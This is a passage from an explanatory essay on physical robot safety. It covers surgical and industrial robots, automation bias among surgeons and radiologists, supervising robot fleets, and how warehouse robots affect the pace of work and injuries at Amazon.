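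The number of claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, and the timing fits. But they counted claims without dividing by the number of robots or the hours people spent near them, so the decline does not show how the risk per worker changed. The data also do not establish how well cages work, because it was unclear from 55% of the claims whether the robot had one. Only four claims came from the entire transportation, warehousing and utilities sector, and the records end in 2020, before many of the newest robots were in use.

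### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these limits work by stopping the robot, on the assumption that a robot at rest is in a safe state, a condition it can enter on a fault without causing harm. This is often true of the picking arm, provided that it does not drop a heavy package on someone's foot when it loses power, but it is less true once the arm has trapped a person. In 1984 a die-casting worker entered a robot's cell without turning off the power, and the robot killed him. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* reports that he had 15 years of experience, had taken a week of robot training three weeks earlier, and was trapped between the back of the robot and a steel safety bar. An emergency stop after the arm had pinned him would have kept him there unless someone could also move the arm away.

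Surgery makes the problem worse. Suppose a robot is clamping a bleeding artery near the gallbladder when a sensor fails. If the robot cuts its power and the jaws open, the patient bleeds. If the jaws stay shut but the whole arm locks, the clamp may tear the artery when the patient's breathing moves the tissue. The robot might do better to keep its grip, let the arm give way slightly and sound an alarm until the surgeon has secured the artery. But this requires power, some working software and a surgeon who can take over. The designer also has to choose a response for each stage of the operation, because the safe state changes. Withdrawing the instrument may be safe just before the clamp closes and dangerous a second later.

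Walking robots also need power to stay safe. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a draft standard, applies to robots that need active control to balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". If a worker presses the emergency stop on a heavy humanoid, it might fall on her. Keeping robots at a distance from people is also only a partial solution. Verdict reported in 2022 that Amazon's wheeled Proteus robot stops when a person steps into its path and continues when the person moves away. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* points out that this works for machines that mainly avoid contact, but humanoids are meant to touch and handle things.

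Safety standards do not yet fully cover these robots. In its notice of a project to write a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, explained that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces. By June 2026 the new standard was still a committee draft. It covers only the robot, and a planned second part will cover its use in particular applications. The revised service-robot standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft, but it leaves out industrial and medical uses. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, argues that existing rules overlook balance and people who have had no training with robots. He chaired the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, which devoted a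 chapter of *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) to stability.

### Rules about meaning

The limits described so far restrict distance, speed and force, but some harmful acts can stay within them. A robot that clips the main bile duct by mistake may use the same force and movement as one that clips the correct duct. A barrier function can keep the clip away from the main duct only if other software has already identified the duct correctly.

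Some researchers try to judge the meaning of an action before the robot performs it. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, call their version an "ethical governor". "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. They trained a small language model on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The governor reads a written description of the robot's task and calculates a risk score:

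$$R = 0.6\,p + 0.2\,U + 0.2\,V$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the task is unsafe, $U$ measures the model's uncertainty, and $V$ is the variance of the two probabilities the model assigns to safe and unsafe. If $R$ is below a threshold, the robot performs the task. Otherwise it moves to a preset safe pose.

The classifier was right about 73% of the time. It wrongly accepted 419 of the 1,285 unsafe descriptions, or about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones. During training, its errors on new examples grew while its errors on the training examples shrank, a sign that it was memorising. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge this overfitting but describe the governor as a conservative filter. That description is hard to reconcile with a classifier that missed more unsafe cases than it falsely flagged. A lower threshold would catch more unsafe cases but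 cause more needless interruptions.

The formula is also flawed because the variance is zero when the model is evenly split and greatest when it is certain. The third term therefore partly cancels the second, which is supposed to add caution in doubtful cases. The governor also receives only text, so "Pass the scalpel to the nurse" reads the same whether the robot holds out the handle or the blade. The researchers tested it on simulated tasks, in which moving to a safe pose could not hurt anyone. A robot holding a clamp on an artery might do great harm by obeying the same override.

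A more modest approach is to turn a specific semantic constraint, one that depends on what the objects are, into a limit on where the robot can move. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that does this with barrier functions. A designer could, for instance, forbid a robot to carry an open cup of water above a laptop. The filter can enforce this rule reliably if it recognises both objects, but it will not protect an object that nobody listed, such as a hearing aid.

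Tests of such rules are new. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) cites LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark for both physical and semantic safety in vision-language-action models. The distinction is useful because a robot can avoid every collision and still do the wrong thing. But someone has to decide which actions count as safe, and the people affected in a hospital or warehouse may disagree.

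### Who chooses the thresholds

Every limit reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. An international committee adopted the pain thresholds, and an integrator applies them to a particular station. The two researchers who developed the ethical governor set its weights by hand. Limits based on pain imply that some knocks to workers are acceptable, even though it is the employer who gains from the extra speed.

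The same question arises when companies try to make safety zones more efficient. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes to track where workers stand, adjust the zones to match, and compare the old and new settings by cost, cycle time and use of space. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people so that the robot can run faster when they are far enough away. Workers may benefit too, since managers have less reason to bypass the safeguards if the robot rarely stops unnecessarily. But if the tracking is wrong, a worker could be hurt. The neural network also puts a learned component back into the safety layer, which was supposed to work regardless of what the learned policy did.

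The 2025 standard requires the integrator's handbook to state the force limits and stopping distances. This helps the company that runs the robot but gives the person beside the robot no say in those numbers. Some of those people may barely know the machine. Of the 158 Ohio claims from the service sector, 114 came from temporary staffing firms, mostly for people working in factories. Suresh and colleagues note that such workers often lack safety training and familiarity with the workplace. An integrator who assumes that everyone near the robot knows where its zones begin accepts a risk on their behalf.

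## What a human supervisor can and cannot do

A force limit cannot prevent a robot from clipping the main bile duct instead of the intended duct, so a hospital would rely on a surgeon to catch that mistake. She has to notice it while watching a screen that rarely shows one. She also has to understand what the robot is about to do, have enough time to act before the clip closes, and have the skill to finish the step herself. The hospital, in turn, has to accept her decision to overrule the robot.

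All five of these conditions have to hold at once. If each held independently in 90% of cases, all five would hold in only about 59%.

Even an excellent surgeon may have too little time to stop a robot's mistake. Suppose the robot closes a clip two seconds after it starts moving towards the wrong duct. If the surgeon needs one second to notice the movement, another to recognise the duct and a third to take the controls, she will be too late, although others may still blame her. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "recoverability" for whether the operator can recognise a failure, interrupt the system and rescue the patient before the harm becomes irreversible. A designer could improve recoverability by making the robot pause before it closes each clip, which would add little time because the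 operation needs only a few clips.

Standing is easier to overlook because it depends on the institution. Leivaditis and colleagues point out that nominally optional advice can still carry great weight if clinicians routinely defer to it or their institution makes it hard to deviate. For example, a surgeon who has to write a report only when she overrules the robot has a reason to let it proceed.

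The machine's rules also determine whose command takes priority. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot whose operator can override the automatic controller when they share a task. Limits on force and workspace can override the operator, and an emergency stop overrides everything. This ranking protects against a clumsy operator, but it could block a forceful movement that an emergency justified.

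### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of these difficulties, is a short paper about what happens to operators in industrial process control when a plant runs itself. Designers often automate because they regard the operator as unreliable. Bainbridge found this ironic because designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, and because they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, with little support. In the warehouse, for example, the arm lifts the ordinary boxes and leaves the crushed and tangled ones to the worker.

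*The Ironies of Automation* (Human Factors 101, 2020) quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that taking away the easy parts of a task "can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult". Doing the easy parts keeps operators in practice and aware of the current situation. A surgeon who frees the gallbladder herself learns how inflamed it is, how easily the tissue tears and where the artery runs. If a robot does this work and hands over when bleeding starts, she has to learn all of it while the patient bleeds. The article adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they know how to do both.

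Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Improving the robot may make its remaining errors harder to catch, because the supervisor has less to do and less reason to expect a problem.

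A modern robot can monitor itself and alert its supervisor better than the plants of 1983 did. This helps with faults the robot can detect, such as a failed grip, but a robot that has mistaken one duct for another may detect nothing unusual. In a commentary on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), the roboticist Russell Taylor argues that surgeons and robots need shared awareness of the situation and clear communication of what the surgeon intends. For the gallbladder robot, this could mean showing which structure it has identified as the duct before it moves, so that the surgeon can correct a mistake before the robot cuts.

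### Surgeons and wrong suggestions

Even an attentive surgeon may accept a bad suggestion because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag.

Morais and colleagues looked for this bias in gallbladder surgery, in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* and summarised in STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026). They showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic operations, with overlays that suggested where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, so the researchers knew which ones were wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

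A hospital would care about how these rates work out when most suggestions are right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong, and surgeons respond as they did in the experiment:

| | Correct suggestions | Wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon accepts | 754 | 12 |
| Surgeon rejects | 226 | 8 |
| Total | 980 | 20 |

The surgeons catch 8 errors and let 12 through. They also reject 226 correct suggestions, so only about 3% of their rejections stop an error. Rejecting a correct suggestion need not do harm, since the surgeon may choose an equally good place to cut. But a manager who reviewed all the rejections would find that the robot had nearly always been right, and might press surgeons to overrule it less often.

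The rates might change if errors were this rare. The figures that STITCHES reports, including an overall accuracy of 65.4%, imply that about 160 of the overlays the surgeons judged were correct and nearly a third were wrong. A surgeon who had seen fifty good suggestions in a row might reject fewer correct ones and catch fewer errors.

The experiment also used still frames. In a real operation, the surgeon can move the camera, pull tissue aside and dissect a little more before committing, which could help her see that an overlay is wrong. But she may also be tired or hurried, which could make her more likely to accept it. Some surgeons who accepted a wrong overlay might have chosen the same place unaided, in which case the overlay did not cause the error. The experiment gives good reason to test human review before relying on it, but it doesn't show that 60% of a robot's errors would get past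 surgeons in the operating theatre.

Trials in live surgery could give a better estimate. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists a randomised trial with 70 participants, in which software marks safe and unsafe areas on the operating-room monitor. The mix of patients in these trials matters a great deal. According to O'Keeffe's *The digital scalpel* (2026), almost all the evidence on gallbladder guidance comes from planned operations on organs with little inflammation, whereas inflamed and scarred gallbladders account for most bile duct injuries. The software is most likely to fail in these cases, and the surgeon may find its errors hardest to correct because she can't see the anatomy clearly either.

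### Wrong advice elsewhere in medicine

An earlier study of radiologists found a similar pattern. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) appraises in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez also reports that readers did worse when a system missed a cancer, so a system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem.

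Other studies give much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, once alone and once with AI support, and the automation bias rate was 7%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. These rates count correct judgements that bad advice overturned, whereas Morais and colleagues counted every wrong suggestion that a surgeon accepted, including any she would have agreed with anyway. The lower rates therefore don't show that pathologists resist bad advice better than surgeons do.

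Automation bias also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting.

AI support can still reduce total errors. Leivaditis and colleagues report a study in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 cases of possible knee-ligament injury. With AI support, their average error rate fell from 12.8% to 3.6%. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6 percentage points. Patients as a group were better off with the AI, but some were misdiagnosed because the clinician trusted it. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would miss those patients.

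### Supervising many robots

A warehouse saves little labour if every robot needs its own supervisor. Suppose a company runs 1,000 picking arms, each making 600 picks an hour, and one pick in 1,000 needs a person's help for 30 seconds. Together, the arms need help 600 times an hour, which adds up to 18,000 seconds of work and fully occupies five people. If one pick in 100 needs help, the work occupies 50 people. A fall in reliability from 99.9% to 99% would be hard to notice in a demonstration, but it multiplies the supervisory work by ten.

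The fan-out formula, from research on human-robot interaction, estimates how many robots one person can handle:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Here $NT$ is the neglect time, how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and $IT$ is the intervention time, how long a person needs to put it right. While the person helps one robot, $NT/IT$ others can run by themselves, so the formula adds one for the robot being helped. An arm that needs help once in 1,000 picks runs for 6,000 seconds between requests, so the fan-out is $6000/30 + 1 = 201$ and the fleet needs about five people. At one request in 100 picks, the neglect time is 600 seconds, the fan-out is 21 and the fleet needs about 48 people. This is slightly below 50 because the formula accounts for an arm making no picks while someone is helping it.

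These estimates assume that every request arrives just as someone becomes free. In practice, several arms may need help within a few seconds and then none for a minute. With only five people on duty, nobody could ever rest and the queue of stopped arms would keep growing. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, standard queueing theory suggests that with six people about 59% of requests have to wait, and the average delay over all requests is 18 seconds. A seventh person reduces these figures to 32% and 5 seconds. That person would look idle much of the time, so a manager who wanted to cut costs might remove the position even though it keeps delays short.

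Many arms can also fail from a common cause, such as a faulty software update or a new kind of packaging that reaches every station on the same morning. If 100 arms stop at once, six people need about 40 minutes to clear the backlog, because new requests from the rest of the fleet take up most of their time. A company that hires for the average workload is badly prepared for this. It could limit how many arms a faulty update stops at once by installing updates on a few arms at a time.

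A delay in restarting a warehouse picking arm mostly costs money, but a bleeding patient needs help immediately. If a surgical robot worked alone for 28 minutes and then needed a surgeon for two, its fan-out would be 15, yet no sensible hospital would let one surgeon supervise 15 operations. Even if she supervised only four, and emergencies were independent, there would be a 19% chance that when one patient needed her, at least one of the others did too. For surgery, a hospital should therefore ask how quickly someone can help in the worst case it is prepared to accept. Fan-out is little guide to this because it is based on average times.

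The formula also counts only the problems that someone notices. An arm that lifts two packages without detecting the second doesn't request help, so it seems to need less supervision than an arm that detects its mistakes. The 30 seconds must include the time it takes to work out what happened. A supervisor responsible for 200 arms knows almost nothing about the last few picks of the arm she is called to help. If the company assigns her more arms, she will know even less about each, and the intervention time in the formula may increase.

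### Loss of skill

A supervisor may also have lost the skill needed to take over. Bainbridge described studies in which operators had to move an industrial process to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the process swing above and below the target. She warned that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now perform like a beginner. The operator may also have to take over when a fault calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal running.

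Some evidence of such a decline comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and software can point out likely ones on the screen. A 2025 study of colonoscopies done without this software compared those from before clinics began using it routinely with those from after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

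The study cannot establish that the software caused this fall, because in a before-and-after comparison the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Sánchez, reviewing the study the following year, ranks such findings below those of randomised trials and treats them as a reason for further research. The result also concerns the ability to spot growths, so it provides little evidence about whether a surgeon's manual skill would decline.

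Even if the loss is real, patients might still benefit while the software is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for a gain of this size. This trade-off is worse when the same doctor is also expected to catch the software's mistakes or take over when it breaks down, because both tasks require unaided skill.

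Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, say nobody has yet established that AI causes cardiac surgeons to lose manual skill, though they consider it a plausible danger. They recommend that training programmes measure how well surgeons perform without assistance.

Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. Bainbridge noted that the people monitoring automated plants in her time had often learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this background. The first surgeons to supervise a gallbladder robot will probably have removed hundreds of gallbladders themselves. Their successors will need cases to practise on, so a hospital may have to keep assigning some operations to people even after the robot can do them well.

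### Which remedies work

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* concludes that measures to reduce automation bias can help but cannot reliably remove it, and that heavy workloads and time pressure make the bias more likely. There is little evidence for each measure, and most of it comes from tasks much slower than supervising a robot.

One proposal is to display the system's uncertainty, for instance by drawing the duct in a paler colour where the software's confidence is low. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists this as a possible remedy but does not test it. The display can help only if the software's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. Software trained on healthy-looking gallbladders may be wrong about an inflamed one and still report high confidence.

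Hiding the AI outputs most likely to mislead clinicians could reduce automation bias by 41.7%, according to an estimate in the knee-ligament study. On the study's figures, the total error rate would fall from 3.6% to about 2.9% if clinicians made no new errors on the cases where they lost the AI's help. The estimate is promising, but a hospital would still have to test it with clinicians who work without the hidden outputs.

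Under another proposal, the surgeon marks the duct before she sees the robot's choice, and the robot waits if the two differ. This prevents the suggestion from shaping her first judgement and leaves a record of it. However, the pathologists in Aubreville's experiment also made unaided estimates, and some of them still abandoned correct ones after receiving wrong advice.

The method also does nothing when the person and the machine make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes a study in which physicians almost never revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of the study's errors. In gallbladder surgery, scarring could easily mislead both the surgeon and software that uses the same camera image. A separate source of information would be more useful here. O'Keeffe recommends fluorescence imaging, which makes the bile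 ducts visible under near-infrared light, as the best-validated way for a surgeon in a remote hospital to clarify the anatomy. It would be worth testing whether surgeons who use it also catch more wrong overlays.

There is stronger experimental evidence that small obstacles discourage people from correcting a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Designers can make a simple change in response, which is to make suggestions as easy to reject as to accept, although labelling data at a desk is very different from interrupting an operation.

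General training in using AI seems insufficient by itself. Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had this training. The training may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse.

Velicki and colleagues propose drills that simulate a navigation failure, a device breakdown, or a wrong software prompt that the surgeon has to disagree with. They cite older randomised evidence that practice in virtual reality improved performance in the operating room. This supports using simulators to teach surgical skill, but it doesn't show that rehearsing robot failures helps surgeons notice real ones. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and learned policies are likely to produce many of those. A hospital could at least insert wrong suggestions into simulated operations without warning, to find out how many its surgeons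 catch. The drills would matter most for the most reliable robots, since these give surgeons the least practice with failures during real operations.

Designers can also keep the person involved in the work. Chen and colleagues had ten novices use the construction robot to drill, place brackets and fasten screws in a laboratory. When everything was well calibrated, the robot did best working by itself. In the drilling tests, when the researchers introduced disturbances too large for its program to correct, shared control worked better, and the operators found it much less demanding than teleoperation. The study supports giving people an active part when conditions are uncertain. But each operator had only one robot to attend to, so the study doesn't show that a supervisor of 200 arms could take such an active part.

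The best evidence in favour of human review comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, summarised by Sánchez, which tested a complete working arrangement. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. The AI-supported group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. The trial showed that people and software together could outperform the existing arrangement in one well-defined task, though it did not eliminate automation bias. The radiologists could also look at each image for as long as they needed, while a surgeon supervising a moving instrument may have only seconds.

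## How warehouse robots set the pace of human work

Most people in a robotic warehouse pick, pack or load goods that robots bring them; they do not supervise the robots. The timing of the deliveries largely determines how fast they work. Limits on a robot's speed and its distance from workers can prevent collisions, but they do not reduce how many times an hour a worker has to reach into a shelf. Much of the evidence is about Amazon. Academics, unions and a US Senate committee have studied injuries in its warehouses.

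### From the order to the shelf

When a customer orders a phone charger, software assigns the item to a picking station in a warehouse that stocks it. A robot drives under the shelves that hold the charger and carries them to the station. The picker takes the charger, scans it and puts it in a container. The robot leaves, and another brings the next item. Each scan is timestamped, so software can calculate how many items the picker handles per hour. At some stations, a robotic arm does the picking instead.

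In a traditional warehouse, the picker walks to the goods. *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, points out that shelf-carrying robots spare workers kilometres of walking but also remove some of the natural pauses between tasks. The table compares a picker who walks with a printed list and one who stands at a robotic station.

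| Decision | Walking picker | Picker at a robotic station |
|---|---|---|
| Which item comes next | She can rearrange the list | Software sets the order |
| Which route to take | She chooses the aisles | Software routes the robots |
| When to rest her arms | While she walks | When no shelf is waiting |
| How fast to work | She varies her speed within the manager's target | The arrival of shelves and the manager's target leave her little choice |

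Warehouses began controlling the pace of work before they used robots. Many traditional warehouses use handheld scanners to direct pickers from item to item, and their managers also set targets. But a picker who walks between items can slow down for a few minutes when their shoulder hurts and catch up later.

Suppose a picker takes 8 seconds to pick each item and another 28 seconds to walk to the next shelf. She picks 100 items an hour. If robots bring her the next shelf 4 seconds after each pick, she picks 300. She makes three times as many reaches at the same speed, and her arms rest for a third of the hour instead of more than three-quarters.

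These numbers are invented, but the real differences may be about as large. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* describes online posts in which Amazon workers reported pick rates two to three times higher at some robotic sites. The investigative outlet Reveal found that quotas quadrupled after the robots arrived, according to The Daily Beast's *Amazon Misled Public on Worker Safety Data*.

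### What the newer systems change

Amazon's DeepFleet is a set of AI models that coordinates the traffic of mobile robots. Infobae reports the company's claim that DeepFleet cuts the robots' travel time by 10%. In the example above, shelves that arrive sooner would shorten the picker's 4-second rest. Amazon could also use the gain to run fewer robots or save energy, which *Amazon's Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%* (Ticong, 2025) lists among the company's aims. The 10% figure covers the robots' travel time, so it doesn't measure the effect on workers.

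Vulcan, a robotic arm with force sensors, picks and stows goods in the top and bottom rows of the shelves. Amazon says this spares workers awkward stretching and crouching, which is plausible. But they are left with the middle rows, where one pick is much like the next, so their movements may become more repetitive as well as easier.

Amazon's Proteus robot moves heavy carts through areas where people work. A new version accepts instructions in ordinary language. Amazon is testing it in its laboratories and expects to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* quotes Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon Robotics: "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing." A worker who can give a robot a task has more authority over it than one who waits for robots to bring shelves, but the software still sets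 the order when two workers ask for a cart at once.

Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, warns that robots working close to people can "dictate the pace of work", as IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports. The phrase describes workers' experience well, but the control they lose passes to managers, who decide how many robots to run, how much stock to send to each station and what rate to expect.

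### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

The most careful study of how this affects workers' health, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, *ILR Review*, 2025), compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones. It found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe injuries. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, are those that cause someone to miss work. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, and often lead to lighter duties.

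Accounts of the data differ, possibly because the sample changed between versions of the study. IBTimes UK describes records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, which summarises an earlier version, gives more than 140 warehouses and the years 2016 to 2020. Both periods end before Amazon introduced Proteus, Vulcan or the Robin arms, so the results mainly concern robots that carry shelves.

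The earlier version, a working paper by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), lists "difference-in-differences-in-differences" among its keywords. Researchers use this method to try to rule out explanations other than the one under study. Suppose, with groups and numbers chosen only for illustration, that injuries in busy weeks rise by 3 per 100 workers at robotic warehouses and by 1 at traditional ones. Subtracting gives 2, which excludes whatever makes busy weeks worse everywhere. If the same calculation gives 0.5 for office staff, who never work with the robots, a researcher can subtract that too and attribute the remaining 1.5 to the robots. Every version of the method assumes that nothing else would have produced the remaining gap. But Amazon did not choose sites for robots at random. If it put them in warehouses that were going to speed up anyway, a researcher using this method could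 wrongly attribute part of that change to the robots.

Burtch and colleagues conclude that the faster pace explains at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries. The rise was especially sharp when demand peaked, around the winter holidays and Amazon's summer sale, Prime Day, which fits this explanation. Workers also put in longer hours during these periods, but that would explain the gap between robotic and other sites only if longer hours affected robotic sites more. Less varied work is another possible cause, and slowing the pace alone would not fix it.

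The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at traditional sites, but they also reported higher targets. The repetition left some burnt out and others "zoned out". The posts may help explain why injuries changed, but they are weak evidence of how common these experiences are, since people chose whether to post and nobody verified what they wrote.

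Whether robots increase injuries overall depends on the ratio of non-severe to severe injuries beforehand. With the study's percentages, the total rises if a traditional warehouse has more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones. Figures in *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US unions, imply that Amazon's US facilities had about 150 for every 100 in 2020. At that ratio, the total would be about 30% higher at a robotic site. According to Infobae, Senator Bernie Sanders has cited internal Amazon data in which the injury rate was 28% higher at robotic sites. The 2020 figures already mix both types of site, so the close match is partly luck, but it makes an overall increase more likely.

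An employer can change an injury's classification from severe to non-severe by giving the injured worker light duties instead of time off. Between 2020 and 2024, Amazon's lost-time injuries fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 full-time workers, while its light-duty injuries rose from 3.3 to 4.5. Injuries may have become milder, or managers may have assigned light duties more often. If robotic warehouses had more light work to offer, this could explain some of the 40% fall in severe injuries.

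### Why the injury figures disagree

Other comparisons seem to contradict the study. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports Reveal's finding that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was more than 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses. The difference may come largely from how "serious" is defined. The Strategic Organizing Center, for example, counts a light-duty case as serious, whereas Burtch and colleagues generally treat it as non-severe. A warehouse with fewer broken bones but many more strained shoulders would therefore look safer under Burtch and colleagues' definition and more dangerous under the Center's.

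The coalition reports 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's US warehouses in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon replies that its global rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 43% from 2019 to 2025. It also says its lost-time injury rate fell by 70%.

Even if all these figures are correct, they don't establish whether robotic sites are safer than traditional ones. Suppose that in 2019 robotic sites had 9 injuries per 100 workers and traditional sites had 6, and that better training then cut both rates by a third, to 6 and 4. Amazon could truthfully announce a large improvement even though its robotic sites still had a 50% higher injury rate. The company-wide rate can also change when workers move from one type of site to the other. The coalition's comparison doesn't settle the question either, because Amazon differs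 from its competitors in delivery speed and management as well as in its use of robots.

The choice of starting year matters too. Amazon starts in 2019, while the coalition starts in 2020 and finds that the US rate fell only from 6.6 to 6.0 by 2024. But 2020 was unusual, since Amazon relaxed production pressure during the pandemic and injuries dropped. The rate rose to 7.9 in 2021. The coalition's figures also end a year earlier than Amazon's, and Amazon reports that its recordable rate in US warehousing improved another 16% in 2025.

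Amazon compares itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 workers, but the coalition objects that Amazon employs 79% of the people in that group. The group's average injury rate is therefore bound to resemble Amazon's. The Nation (2024) reported that Amazon accounted for 86% of the injuries at large warehouses, which, given its share of the workers, implies an injury rate about 1.6 times that of the others. The size of Amazon's buildings therefore doesn't explain the whole gap.

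### What Amazon's own studies found about speed

The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), then chaired by Sanders, investigated Amazon for 18 months, and its majority staff published the results in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). The committee found that Amazon recorded 30% more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds* (2024). This is another comparison between companies, but the investigators also obtained internal Amazon studies that deal directly with pace.

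One of these, Project Soteria, examined two temporary pandemic policies in 2020. Amazon had given workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed speed requirements. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* says the study found that both policies lowered injury risks and recommended making them permanent. Company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity.

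Another study, Project Elderwand, estimated in 2021 that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds, before her risk of a lower-back injury increased. Silicon UK reports that Amazon did not adopt rules to keep workers below this limit. Software that already counts picks could easily warn a manager when someone approached it, although the software would first have to estimate how many movements each pick involves.

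Amazon calls the committee's main premise flawed. It argues that if speed caused injuries, they should have risen as its operations became faster, but they fell. This is a fair objection to the claim that speed alone determines the injury rate. It does not show that speed is harmless, because Amazon also spent more than $2.5 billion on safety after 2019, and injuries might have fallen further at a slower pace. Soteria offers better evidence because it examined what happened when Amazon relaxed its speed rules. But the pandemic changed much else in the warehouses, and the public account of the study comes from investigators who were strongly critical of Amazon.

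Regulators have not settled whether robots cause physical strain among warehouse workers. In December 2024 the US Department of Labor announced an agreement that requires Amazon to better protect workers from such strain at the sites covered. Amazon emphasises that the department withdrew all but one of its citations over physical strain, and that a judge in Washington State had dismissed similar claims. The agreement did not establish whether robots had caused the hazards.

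### Safer but with less control

A worker at a robotic station may be less likely to break a bone than a picker who walks, and still have less say over her work. An employer can protect her from injury without letting her make decisions, and could in principle schedule every reach and rest so well that she never got hurt but had no control over the pace.

Control over the pace of work matters partly because it protects workers from injury. A worker feels an ache in her wrist long before anyone records an injury, and if she can slow down then, she may prevent one. The injuries that increased at robotic sites are mostly ones that develop gradually like this. Someone who spends forty hours a week at a station also has reason to want some influence over how she spends them, even if her body would tolerate the pace.

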